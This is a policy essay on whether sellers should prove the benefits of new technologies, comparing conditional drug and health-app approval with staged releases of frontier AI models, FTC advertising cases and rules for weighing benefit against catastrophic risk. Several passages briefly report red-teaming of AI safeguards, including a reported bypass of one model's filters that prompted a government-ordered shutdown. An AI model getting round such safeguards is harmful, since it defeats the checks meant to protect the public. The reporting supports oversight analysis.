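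Automatic expiry makes withdrawal easier because it puts the burden of proof on the company instead of the payer. In Germany this worked for most of the failed apps, but sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, was an exception. BfArM removed it after 24 months for lack of proven benefit, but a court ordered the agency to put it back while the company sued, and insurers went on paying €690 for it. The company entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, with possible refund claims of more than €10 million outstanding, and the app left the directory for good only in January 2026, after another court ruling. A lower price during the trial period would have protected the insurers better than a right to refunds. In 2025, several app makers voluntarily cut their prices after the first year, which reduced the amount they might later owe.

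Germany plans to add payment by results from January 2027, cutting an app's price by the share of users who give up within 28 days, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). The dropout rate is easy to measure and hard for a company to dispute, but tying the price to it rewards continued use, which is again a surrogate. The app makers' association points out that some patients stop because they have already reached their goal. Germany also exempts apps whose main function relies on AI from its price ceilings, so the newest kind of product has the weakest price controls while its benefit is still unproven.

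### Was early access worth it anyway?

A scheme that produces its evidence late may still have saved lives in the meantime, because dying patients can't wait five years for evidence. Imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia, reached patients early through accelerated approval. Naci and colleagues tried to quantify such gains by estimating what happened to Medicare patients who received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if the FDA hadn't decided by then.

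About 179,000 people got early access and gained roughly 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and four of the 90 uses appeared to shorten life.

Early access can be justified despite this unevenness, because a regulator that can't tell in advance which three approvals will matter has to let in some that won't. The extra cost is a more serious objection. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, while American assessors usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable. At $150,000 per year of life, the same money could have bought 134,000 years. Medicare has no fixed budget, so it might not have spent the savings on other patients, but taxpayers and members would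 have kept the money.

Much of the waste came from keeping poor drugs under provisional approval for too long. In breast cancer, the average wait for the FDA's final decision was 16 months for drugs that lengthened life and 36 months for those that did not. Companies with good results have every reason to submit them quickly, so early access lasted longer for the less effective drugs. Medicare paid $4.5 million for each year of life gained in breast cancer, compared with about $26,000 in melanoma.

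When Naci and colleagues assumed that early access would last only 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the overall cost fell by a third, to about $179,000 per year of life. That is still expensive, but the reduction would not have required the FDA to turn away any of these drugs at the start.

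## Could frontier AI be released on condition that evidence follows?

Frontier developers sometimes give a model to a small group before releasing it to everyone, much like allowing a treatment "only in research" (OIR). The closest case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure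 open-source software.

The claimed benefit was a head start for defenders. If they could fix their software before attackers had models of similar ability, billions of people would be safer. Anthropic promised to share what it learned, but its announcement included no comparator, target or date for judging the result.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after six weeks, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a real final outcome but only a single case.

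Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. But of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, only 75 had a fix. Anthropic said that maintainers usually get 90 days, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overwhelmed and some had asked it to slow down.

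The 90-day explanation has weakened over time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 fixes for flaws of any severity in May. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has since checked Anthropic's public ledger several times, including in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

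| Date in 2026 | Flaws found | Marked as fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (Anthropic; Coopersmith) | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| September (Garrity) | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November (VulnCheck) | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

These figures understate what the project achieved, because companies such as Mozilla mostly fix their own code. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the project's total in October at 129,000 or more verified flaws. The ledger may also miss fixes, since Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard in September, when Garrity could find only 202. Even 421 would be under 2% of the flaws found. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

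The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had been patched. Some secrecy is reasonable because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could still show the list to an outside evaluator in confidence.

It is also unclear how much of the discovery was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.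 Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which could still save people a lot of work.

The final outcome to look for is fewer successful attacks. By November, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of flaws attackers exploit was not growing from year to year. That might mean defenders are keeping up or that attackers do well enough with old flaws, and nobody can tell which without a comparison group.

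None of this evidence determined when Anthropic widened access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join once they met its security requirements. It added that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

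Anthropic said the safeguards had changed. Filters now passed risky requests to a weaker model, and outsiders had found no general way around them in over 1,000 hours of trying. Anthropic mentioned Glasswing as an early sign of the good such models could do, but did not make the release depend on how many flaws anyone had fixed. Glasswing therefore restricted access as OIR does, but did not include the study that OIR requires.

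### Astra and Model 2

OpenAI followed a similar path with its Astra model. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to a model. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then planned to give Astra's advanced security abilities to a few testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

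The measurements OpenAI published to support this decision were about harm. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also said that helping defenders was central to its approach, but did not say how it would find out whether Astra had helped them.

Anthropic's Model 2 is the most restricted of the three. Staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic could easily measure the benefit by randomly assigning some tasks to Model 2 and others to an older model, as METR did with programmers, but it has announced no requirement to do so. It has also become less confident in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements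 in its models.

### What NICE's advisers propose

Hill and colleagues, who advise NICE, have proposed ways to adapt conditional approval to health software that keeps changing. Three of these are directly relevant to staged releases.

NICE would tie each recommendation to a particular version, set-up and use, and state in advance which changes require a review. Suppose NICE recommends a triage tool that flags urgent patients for a clinician. If a hospital later lets the tool book appointments by itself, the recommendation would no longer cover it, even if the name and underlying model are the same. Contracts would specify who must notice and report such changes, since a supplier may not know what a hospital has altered.

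The supplier would also submit a change plan, modelled on one that the US Food and Drug Administration uses. The plan would set out which updates the supplier expects to make, how it will test them, what standard they must meet and how users will hear about them. NICE would use the plan to decide when to reassess the product, but would not approve the plan. The plan matters most for products whose small monthly updates are each harmless alone but add up to a different product within a year.

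Finally, NICE would make access conditional on further evidence and set explicit criteria for ending it. For the triage tool, the hospital might track errors, fairness between patient groups and demand on other services. NICE would restrict or withdraw its recommendation if the results crossed an agreed limit or if nobody monitored the tool. Buyers would need contracts that let them switch the product off.

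Hill and colleagues consider none of the three ready for immediate use. They rate version-specific guidance and conditional access as moderately feasible, since NICE already does something similar for drugs, though it would need to pilot both. Change plans are a longer-term project because NICE would have to track updates between reviews. In the near term, NICE could make companies justify their comparator and include the running costs of monitoring and updates.

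NICE can't link its guidance to a particular set-up without a standard way to describe one, and it can't enforce that link unless it is told about updates. Hill and colleagues put both the standard description and the change plan in their least feasible group, so the middle group may have to wait for both, even though it is rated more feasible.

### A scheme for a general-purpose model

A conditional scheme for a frontier model would need six parts. The table fills them in for a model like Mythos Preview.

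| Part | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Named use | Finding and fixing serious flaws in software that hospitals and utilities run | Choosing the most flattering benefit afterwards |
| Comparator | The same staff and budget with the best public model | Crediting the model with the effect of extra spending |
| Final outcome | Successful attacks, with flaws fixed on users' machines as an early measure | Counting discoveries that nobody acts on |
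| Independent evaluator | A body the developer does not choose, with confidential access to unfixed flaws | Records that outsiders cannot reconcile |
| Deadline | Nine months | Schemes that stay open for a decade |
| Default | Users return to the public model | Leaving it to somebody else to prove failure |

Anthropic had a good opportunity to run such a study in June, when it was adding about 150 organisations to a scheme that could not yet take everyone. It could have chosen half of them at random to get Mythos Preview at once and given it to the other half six months later. The second group would have received equal funding to use a public model while they waited. With 75 organisations in each group, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the number of serious flaws they fixed.

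Attacks are harder to study because they are rarer. Suppose 1% of organisations suffer a serious attack through a software flaw each year, and the model halves that. A one-year trial would need about 4,700 organisations in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect. The first decision would therefore have to be based on the early measure, and the evaluator would keep counting attacks afterwards.

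Some people would object to drawing lots because a power company left waiting might be attacked, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The evaluator could exempt the most urgent cases. For the rest, a lottery would change who waited but not how many, because Anthropic was already admitting organisations in batches. A harder problem is that many organisations run the same software, so a fix made by one group also protects the other, and the trial would understate the benefit.

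The evaluator would need access and technical skill. Britain's AI Security Institute has both. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute tested the model on simulated attacks, which measured what an attacker could do. Measuring the benefit would require following the defenders, which takes longer and depends on their records.

If Glasswing's partners failed to show a benefit in time, they should by default lose only the extra ability under study. They would go back to a public model with its usual safeguards and could carry on working. The German health-app scheme shows the value of automatic expiry, but an expiry date could do harm if attackers had obtained a similar model by then. A single extension, which only the evaluator could grant, would reduce that danger without letting conditional access continue indefinitely.

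### Where the scheme runs into trouble

Models change faster than trials produce results. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 after 63 days, before the end of the usual 90-day period for fixing even the first flaws. A platform trial suits this pace better than an ordinary trial because it keeps a control group running while new versions are added and old ones are dropped. It compares each version with controls from the same period, since public models improve too.

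Evidence can also carry over from one version to the next, with growing uncertainty. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the number of serious flaws fixed by 20%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and that each update could plausibly shift the effect by another 5 points in either direction. After n updates, the uncertainty is:

√(5² + n × 5²)

It doubles to 10 points after three updates and reaches 15 after eight. By then, there is about a 9% chance that the model no longer helps at all. At one update every two months, the trial would remain useful for about a year. This fails if an update changes the model's task, for example from reporting flaws to installing fixes without anyone's approval. It also fails for outcomes that take years to appear, such as survival after a diagnosis.

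Another difficulty is that one model has thousands of uses. Risk management normally starts with a product's intended use, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier model can do also depends on its instructions and the tools people connect to it. Nobody could run a trial for every use, but a developer could name the few benefits it relies on most to justify the risk and test those.

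This might be enforced with filters like Fable 5's, which treat cybersecurity separately from biology and chemistry. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology filters for selected researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones. A developer can therefore allow access to one capability for a study while restricting the others. The filters are imprecise, though, and at launch they sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to a weaker model.

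Everyday uses such as writing or tutoring have no such switch, so the developer would have to randomise the rollout. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it limited subscribers' access at first. A developer in that position could choose at random which companies or schools get a model first, then compare results. But a model might save millions of people a few minutes each without producing a detectable change in any one company. Such gains could be a large part of the total benefit, and a buyer would still have to estimate them from weaker evidence.

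A stop rule works only if somebody can stop the model. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

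A frontier model can be released on this condition if it runs on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the weights, the files that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy, and the release can't be undone. The best approach is to study a hosted version first and publish the weights only if the results justify it. But developers can't learn from a hosted trial what people will do once they have removed the safeguards. They may also overlook a benefit of open weights, such as letting a hospital run the model without sending patient data to another company.

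It can't control what other developers publish either. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, considers it too late to keep such abilities from attackers. That was probably an overstatement in June. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but it also found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. A nine-month trial would finish before that lead ran out only if it started before release.

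Competition also weakens a condition that binds only one developer. Customers can switch to a company that imposes no conditions on them, and the restricted model's benefit over the best public model shrinks as other developers catch up. In early June, Anthropic expected many companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating.

A common rule would solve much of this. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but it is asking for safety tests, not proof of benefit. The US government has shown that it can hold models back. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request, but describes the arrangements as ad hoc. A national rule would also not cover developers in other countries.

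Large buyers such as banks and governments could act sooner by insisting on a randomised rollout. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so these buyers would have some influence over every company that wanted their business. They would have no influence over a model like Model 2, which its developer uses but does not sell.

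## Who should have to prove the benefit?

A bank or a government department can refuse to buy an AI system until it has seen a trial. Most people who use AI don't have that influence, so they depend on what the law requires of sellers. When nobody has good evidence about a product, it can stay on sale if the law requires a regulator to prove harm, but not if the maker has to prove a benefit first.

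| Setting | Who carries the burden | What they have to show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The maker | That the drug works and its benefits outweigh its harms | Before sale |
| Advertising in the United States | The seller | A reasonable basis for whatever it claims | Before making the claim |
| High-impact AI in US federal agencies | The agency | The benefit it expects, compared with its existing process | Before use |
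| A US case against an unfair product | The regulator | Substantial harm that the benefits do not outweigh | Usually after sale |
| Ordinary sale of AI in most countries | Nobody | Nothing about benefit | Never |

### What sellers owe

Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have had to show that a medicine works, normally in controlled trials, before they can sell it. Some AI products face similar checks because they are medical devices. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI medical devices by May 2024. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can avoid these checks by never declaring a medical purpose.

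Advertisers have a lighter duty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced in a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer that a seller needs a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it. As *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains, a claim without one breaks the law even if it is true. Under its advertising policy, the FTC judges how much evidence is enough partly by the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, and the cost of testing it. HTA uses much the same reasoning to judge whether evidence is adequate for a decision.

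Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, and points out that the same standard applies when the customer is a business. The table shows where four cases stood in August 2026. It is based on DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) and, for Cox Media Group, an FTC announcement (2026).

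| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | It was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text | Final order against efficacy claims without reliable evidence |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Their AI chose adverts using conversations overheard by people's devices | The service used no voice data and resold email lists | Final orders, with payments of $930,000 in total |
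| Air AI | Buyers of its AI business opportunity were likely to earn a substantial income | The company had no adequate support for the claim | Proposed order with a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment |
| FBA Machine | Online shops run with AI guaranteed an income | Customers lost more than $15 million | Proposed settlement with a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |

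Workado made the mistake of relying on what GRADE users would call indirect evidence. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind its detector could accurately classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing text. Workado must now keep the evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work and describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Other AI sellers could do this voluntarily at little cost.

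The National Advertising Division, an industry body whose decisions are not legally binding, reviewed Microsoft's advertising claim that 67% to 75% of people using its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. It decided that the underlying study showed only a perception of productivity, which was a poor fit for an objective claim, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow it. *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* (Ticong, 2025) reports that a British government pilot of Copilot also found satisfied staff but no evidence of higher productivity. By the Division's standard, Microsoft could probably say that clinicians reported saving five minutes with its scribe, but could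 not present that saving as a fact.

Advertising law covers only what a seller chooses to claim, so a developer can avoid the duty to prove a benefit by promising less or by talking about the future. Fleischaker notes that statements about plans may carry different risks from claims about what a product does now. A forecast that AI will speed up cures would probably need much less support than a claim that today's model detects cancer.

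The FTC can act against an unfair product even if the company has deceived nobody, but it then has to prove its case. In 2024 it alleged that Rytr, an AI writing tool, could produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. The FTC cancelled that agreement in December 2025 under new leadership. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to cause injury or that any harm outweighed its benefits.

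The complaint was weak because it identified no published false reviews. But the new commissioners did not measure Rytr's benefits either. They reasoned that consumers generally gain from new tools, even though people can misuse almost all of them. An unproven benefit therefore counted in the seller's favour, whereas a drug company normally cannot sell a drug until it has proven the benefit.

### What government users owe

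The US government requires its own agencies to assess the benefit of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and document the benefit it expects compared with its existing process, along with direct costs and any savings. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review this assessment, and the official who accepts the remaining risk must sign it.

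This is more than Anthropic's policy requires, because agencies have to name a comparator. But they may support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an official's reasoned opinion could be enough. The benefit does not have to exceed the costs or risks. Agencies must monitor each system and plan to stop using it if it performs badly, but they decide for themselves what counts as bad performance.

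Agencies can also avoid the requirements in several ways. Small, short pilots are exempt. This makes sense because a pilot can supply the missing evidence, but OMB does not require pilots to measure benefit. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. According to Wilkinson (2026), *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive anything in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses.

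Agencies can also decide that a use is not high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions. But the government's personnel office advised in August that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, as Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. An agency that follows this advice may not have to document any benefit from such a tool.

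The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers a wider range of organisations in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, but the framework is voluntary. In the first version, from 2023, NIST asks organisations to examine and document a system's potential benefits and costs, then determine whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether to go ahead. NIST does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

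### The case for making developers prove it

Developers can usually produce evidence about their own products more cheaply than anyone else. They have the usage logs, they know which tests went badly, and they can build measurement into a product before selling it. If buyers had to do the testing, a thousand hospitals might each pay for the same trial of an AI scribe. More likely, none would, because each could wait for another's results.

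A costly test also discourages developers who expect to fail, which was Tetenov's defence of significance tests. Suppose two developers each have a product that would bring society £40 million if it works and cost society £20 million if it doesn't. One developer privately thinks its product has an 80% chance of working, and the other thinks 10%. Each would earn £10 million from sales whether or not its product works. Without a test, both sell. The first product has an expected value of £28 million and the second an expected loss of £14 million, for a combined expected gain of £14 million.

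Now suppose the law requires a £3 million trial, which 90% of working products and 10% of useless ones pass. The first developer has a 74% chance of passing, which is worth £7.4 million in expected sales, so it pays for the trial. The second has an 18% chance, worth £1.8 million, so it gives up. Society's expected gain rises to £25.4 million, even after the cost of the trial. The regulator does not need to know in advance which developer has the better product, because the developers' choices reveal it.

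Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that gathers evidence step by step to persuade an evaluator, such as a drug regulator, to approve its product. They compare ways of dividing authority between the two, measuring social benefit as the sum of both parties' payoffs. They find that when evidence is expensive enough, society does better if the company, rather than the regulator, has the authority.

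### The case against

The example above shows one way a burden of proof can backfire. Suppose both products are a fifth of the size, so that each would bring £8 million or cost £4 million and earn its developer £2 million. If the trial still costs £3 million, neither developer will pay for it, even if it is certain to pass. Society then gets nothing from the two products, when it could have expected a net gain of £2.8 million without the trial. Small firms and products for small groups of users would suffer most.

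Delaying a good product also reduces its benefit, especially if it will soon be out of date. If the product would be useful for two years, a one-year trial before sale could waste half of its benefit. Approval with research avoids this loss, but only if somebody is willing to withdraw the product when the results are bad.

General-purpose models create a further difficulty because their benefits are spread over thousands of uses. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the licensing of frontier AI more broadly. Under the "approval regulation" they consider, a company must run certain experiments and then get a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. This approach is attractive because it makes companies run experiments they might otherwise skip.

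Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless find that a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, and people know too little about some of the possible harms to put probabilities on them. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and many parties are involved in developing and using a model. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* is more favourable to licensing, but recommends several preparations before a government applies it to frontier models.

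Both works are mainly about safety. Proving benefit would be easier than proving safety in one respect, because researchers can measure many benefits in ordinary trials but cannot run a trial of a catastrophe. It would also be harder, because a developer could not test every use of a general-purpose model, and a regulator that required this would in effect ban such models.

Another worry is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large developers can afford trials and might welcome a requirement that keeps out smaller rivals. They could also influence the tests, since the regulator would rely on their expertise. Elected politicians can change a regulator's course too. The FTC cancelled the Rytr agreement after the White House told it to review orders that burden AI innovation, and a licensing agency would face similar pressure over much more valuable products.

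These objections are weaker against a narrower duty. A developer could sell a general-purpose model without proving that every use is beneficial, but would have to prove any benefit it relies on to win a public contract or justify a serious risk. Small firms with low-risk products would have to meet only the existing requirements of advertising law. A developer might still hide its failed trials, a problem Henry and Ottaviani considered in a 2014 draft, so it should have to register all its trials in advance.

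The developer also can't prove everything. Whether a hospital treats more patients with an AI scribe depends partly on the hospital, so the hospital should have to measure this itself before it plans to employ fewer doctors.

### Does willing payment already prove the benefit?

Some people would say that customers have already supplied the proof, since someone who renews an AI subscription every month presumably thinks it is worth more than it costs. This evidence covers thousands of small uses that no trial will ever test, and customers decide for themselves what counts as a benefit.

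Most people use AI without paying, however, so economists have to estimate its value in other ways. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the share who refused each amount, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. They then calculated:

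annual consumer surplus = $124.50 × 115 million users × 12 ≈ $172 billion

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, on the project's web page, gives an updated figure of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The number of users was still growing, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think their total may be too low, because 12% of users said they would not give up AI for a month even for $500, and the calculation caps the value of a month's access at that amount. An average is the right basis for a total, but this one depends heavily on how that small group answered a hypothetical question. Counted at $500 each, those users account for roughly half of the average. The median user would give up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that level, the total would be only $16 billion.

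People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Only a quarter of the users had a paid subscription, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. Actual payments are therefore direct evidence for only a small part of the estimated value.

The bigger problem for a decision about releasing a model is that the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, so its total covers generative AI as a whole. A developer can take credit only for what its own model adds. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued access, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the typical user may find the tools largely interchangeable, in which case most people would lose little if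 any one of them disappeared.

Even the total may be too high if people use AI partly to keep up with one another. A student might refuse to give up AI for a month because classmates would still have it, yet prefer that nobody had it.

Users can also be wrong about what they gain, as the programmers in METR's study were when they thought AI had made them faster. Willingness to pay is fairly good evidence of benefit when people can judge the result for themselves, as with a recipe or a holiday plan. It is poor evidence when they can't, as with a tutor who makes students feel they are learning whether or not they are, or advice about a symptom that would have cleared up anyway. People bought useless medicines for centuries because they couldn't tell whether the medicines worked, which is a large part of the case for making drug companies prove that their products work.

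Finally, payment reflects only what the product is worth to the buyer. Suppose a shop owner pays $10 for an AI tool, earns an extra $100 by using it to write fake reviews, and causes shoppers to lose $150 on bad products. The owner has a surplus of $90 and the developer receives $10, but society is $50 worse off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out effects on other people. Those effects could also be good, such as faster scientific discovery, but with frontier AI they could be catastrophic for people who had no chance to refuse the sale.

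## How should uncertain benefits be weighed against catastrophic risk?

An AI catastrophe could kill people who had no say in the system's sale, so whoever decides whether to release it needs a rule for how much risk is acceptable. Safety regulators in other industries use three main rules, and a benefit claim affects each one differently.

### Three rules for accepting risk

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant may not expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. An operator can't justify exceeding that limit by pointing to the electricity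 the plant would generate.

Benefits still matter to whoever sets a risk threshold, as they do when AI developers set their own. Regulators often advise ignoring benefits once a risk exceeds the threshold, but Koessler and colleagues take this advice to apply only to using a threshold, not to setting one. An inflated benefit claim can do lasting harm when someone is setting a threshold, because it raises the threshold for every later decision.

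Another rule, which comes from British safety law, is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to the harm it would prevent. Many industries combine this rule with two limits. They forbid risks above the upper limit, accept those below the lower one (1 in a million per year for British nuclear plants) and require operators to reduce any in between. Critics find the rule vague and think it can stifle innovation.

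A benefit claim matters here because safety measures can reduce the benefit. Suppose a developer claims that its AI model is worth $100 billion, and a proposed filter would block 5% of useful requests. Based on that claim, the filter would cost $5 billion in lost benefits. It would also cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion. If the regulator treats a cost above three times the gain as grossly disproportionate, the developer can leave the filter out. But if the model is worth only 44% of the claim, the share left after discounting in the earlier software example, the filter costs $2.2 billion. That is below the $3 billion limit, so the developer has to install it.

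The remaining rule is a full cost-benefit comparison, in which the decision-maker goes ahead if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Few regulators seem to have set risk limits this way. Koessler and colleagues found an exception in shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit society should receive for each expected death. The regulators took this ratio from aviation, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out scientific advances and leaves out much of what users gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate of what AI is worth to American users was about 12 times what consumers worldwide paid for it.

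Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it is hard to include harms that nobody can quantify. They mention robust decision-making as one alternative. Planners who use it for climate and disaster risks test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The method is largely untested for frontier AI.

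| Rule | When the benefit counts | What an inflated claim can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | When somebody sets the limit | Loosen the limit for every later release |
| As low as reasonably practicable | When somebody prices the next safety measure | Make a worthwhile safeguard look too expensive |
| Cost-benefit comparison | At every decision | Justify more risk directly |

Copying a ceiling from another industry doesn't avoid the problem, because existing ceilings for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that would kill 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely. For an accident that kills 10 million people, this rule would set the limit at 1 in 100 quadrillion per year, which nobody could verify.

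### The break-even risk

Cost-benefit comparison is the rule under which a benefit claim matters most, and it gives a simple limit:

highest acceptable added risk = expected benefit ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

A benefit of $100 billion justifies an added risk of at most 0.1% of losing $100 trillion. If the buyer or regulator counts only 44% of the claimed benefit, the limit falls to 0.044%.

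The next step is to subtract the benefit people would have had anyway. Suppose the $44 billion benefit would arrive evenly over five years, but rivals will offer an equally good AI model after one year. Rivals would then supply 80% of the benefit, so the release adds only $8.8 billion. The limit falls to about 0.009%, less than a tenth of its original value.

The assumed loss matters at least as much. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At that value, a loss of $100 trillion corresponds to 10 million deaths, somewhat more than the recorded toll of COVID-19. The deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss 800 times as large, and even the full claimed benefit of $100 billion would then justify a risk of only one in 800,000.

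### Rivals belong on both sides

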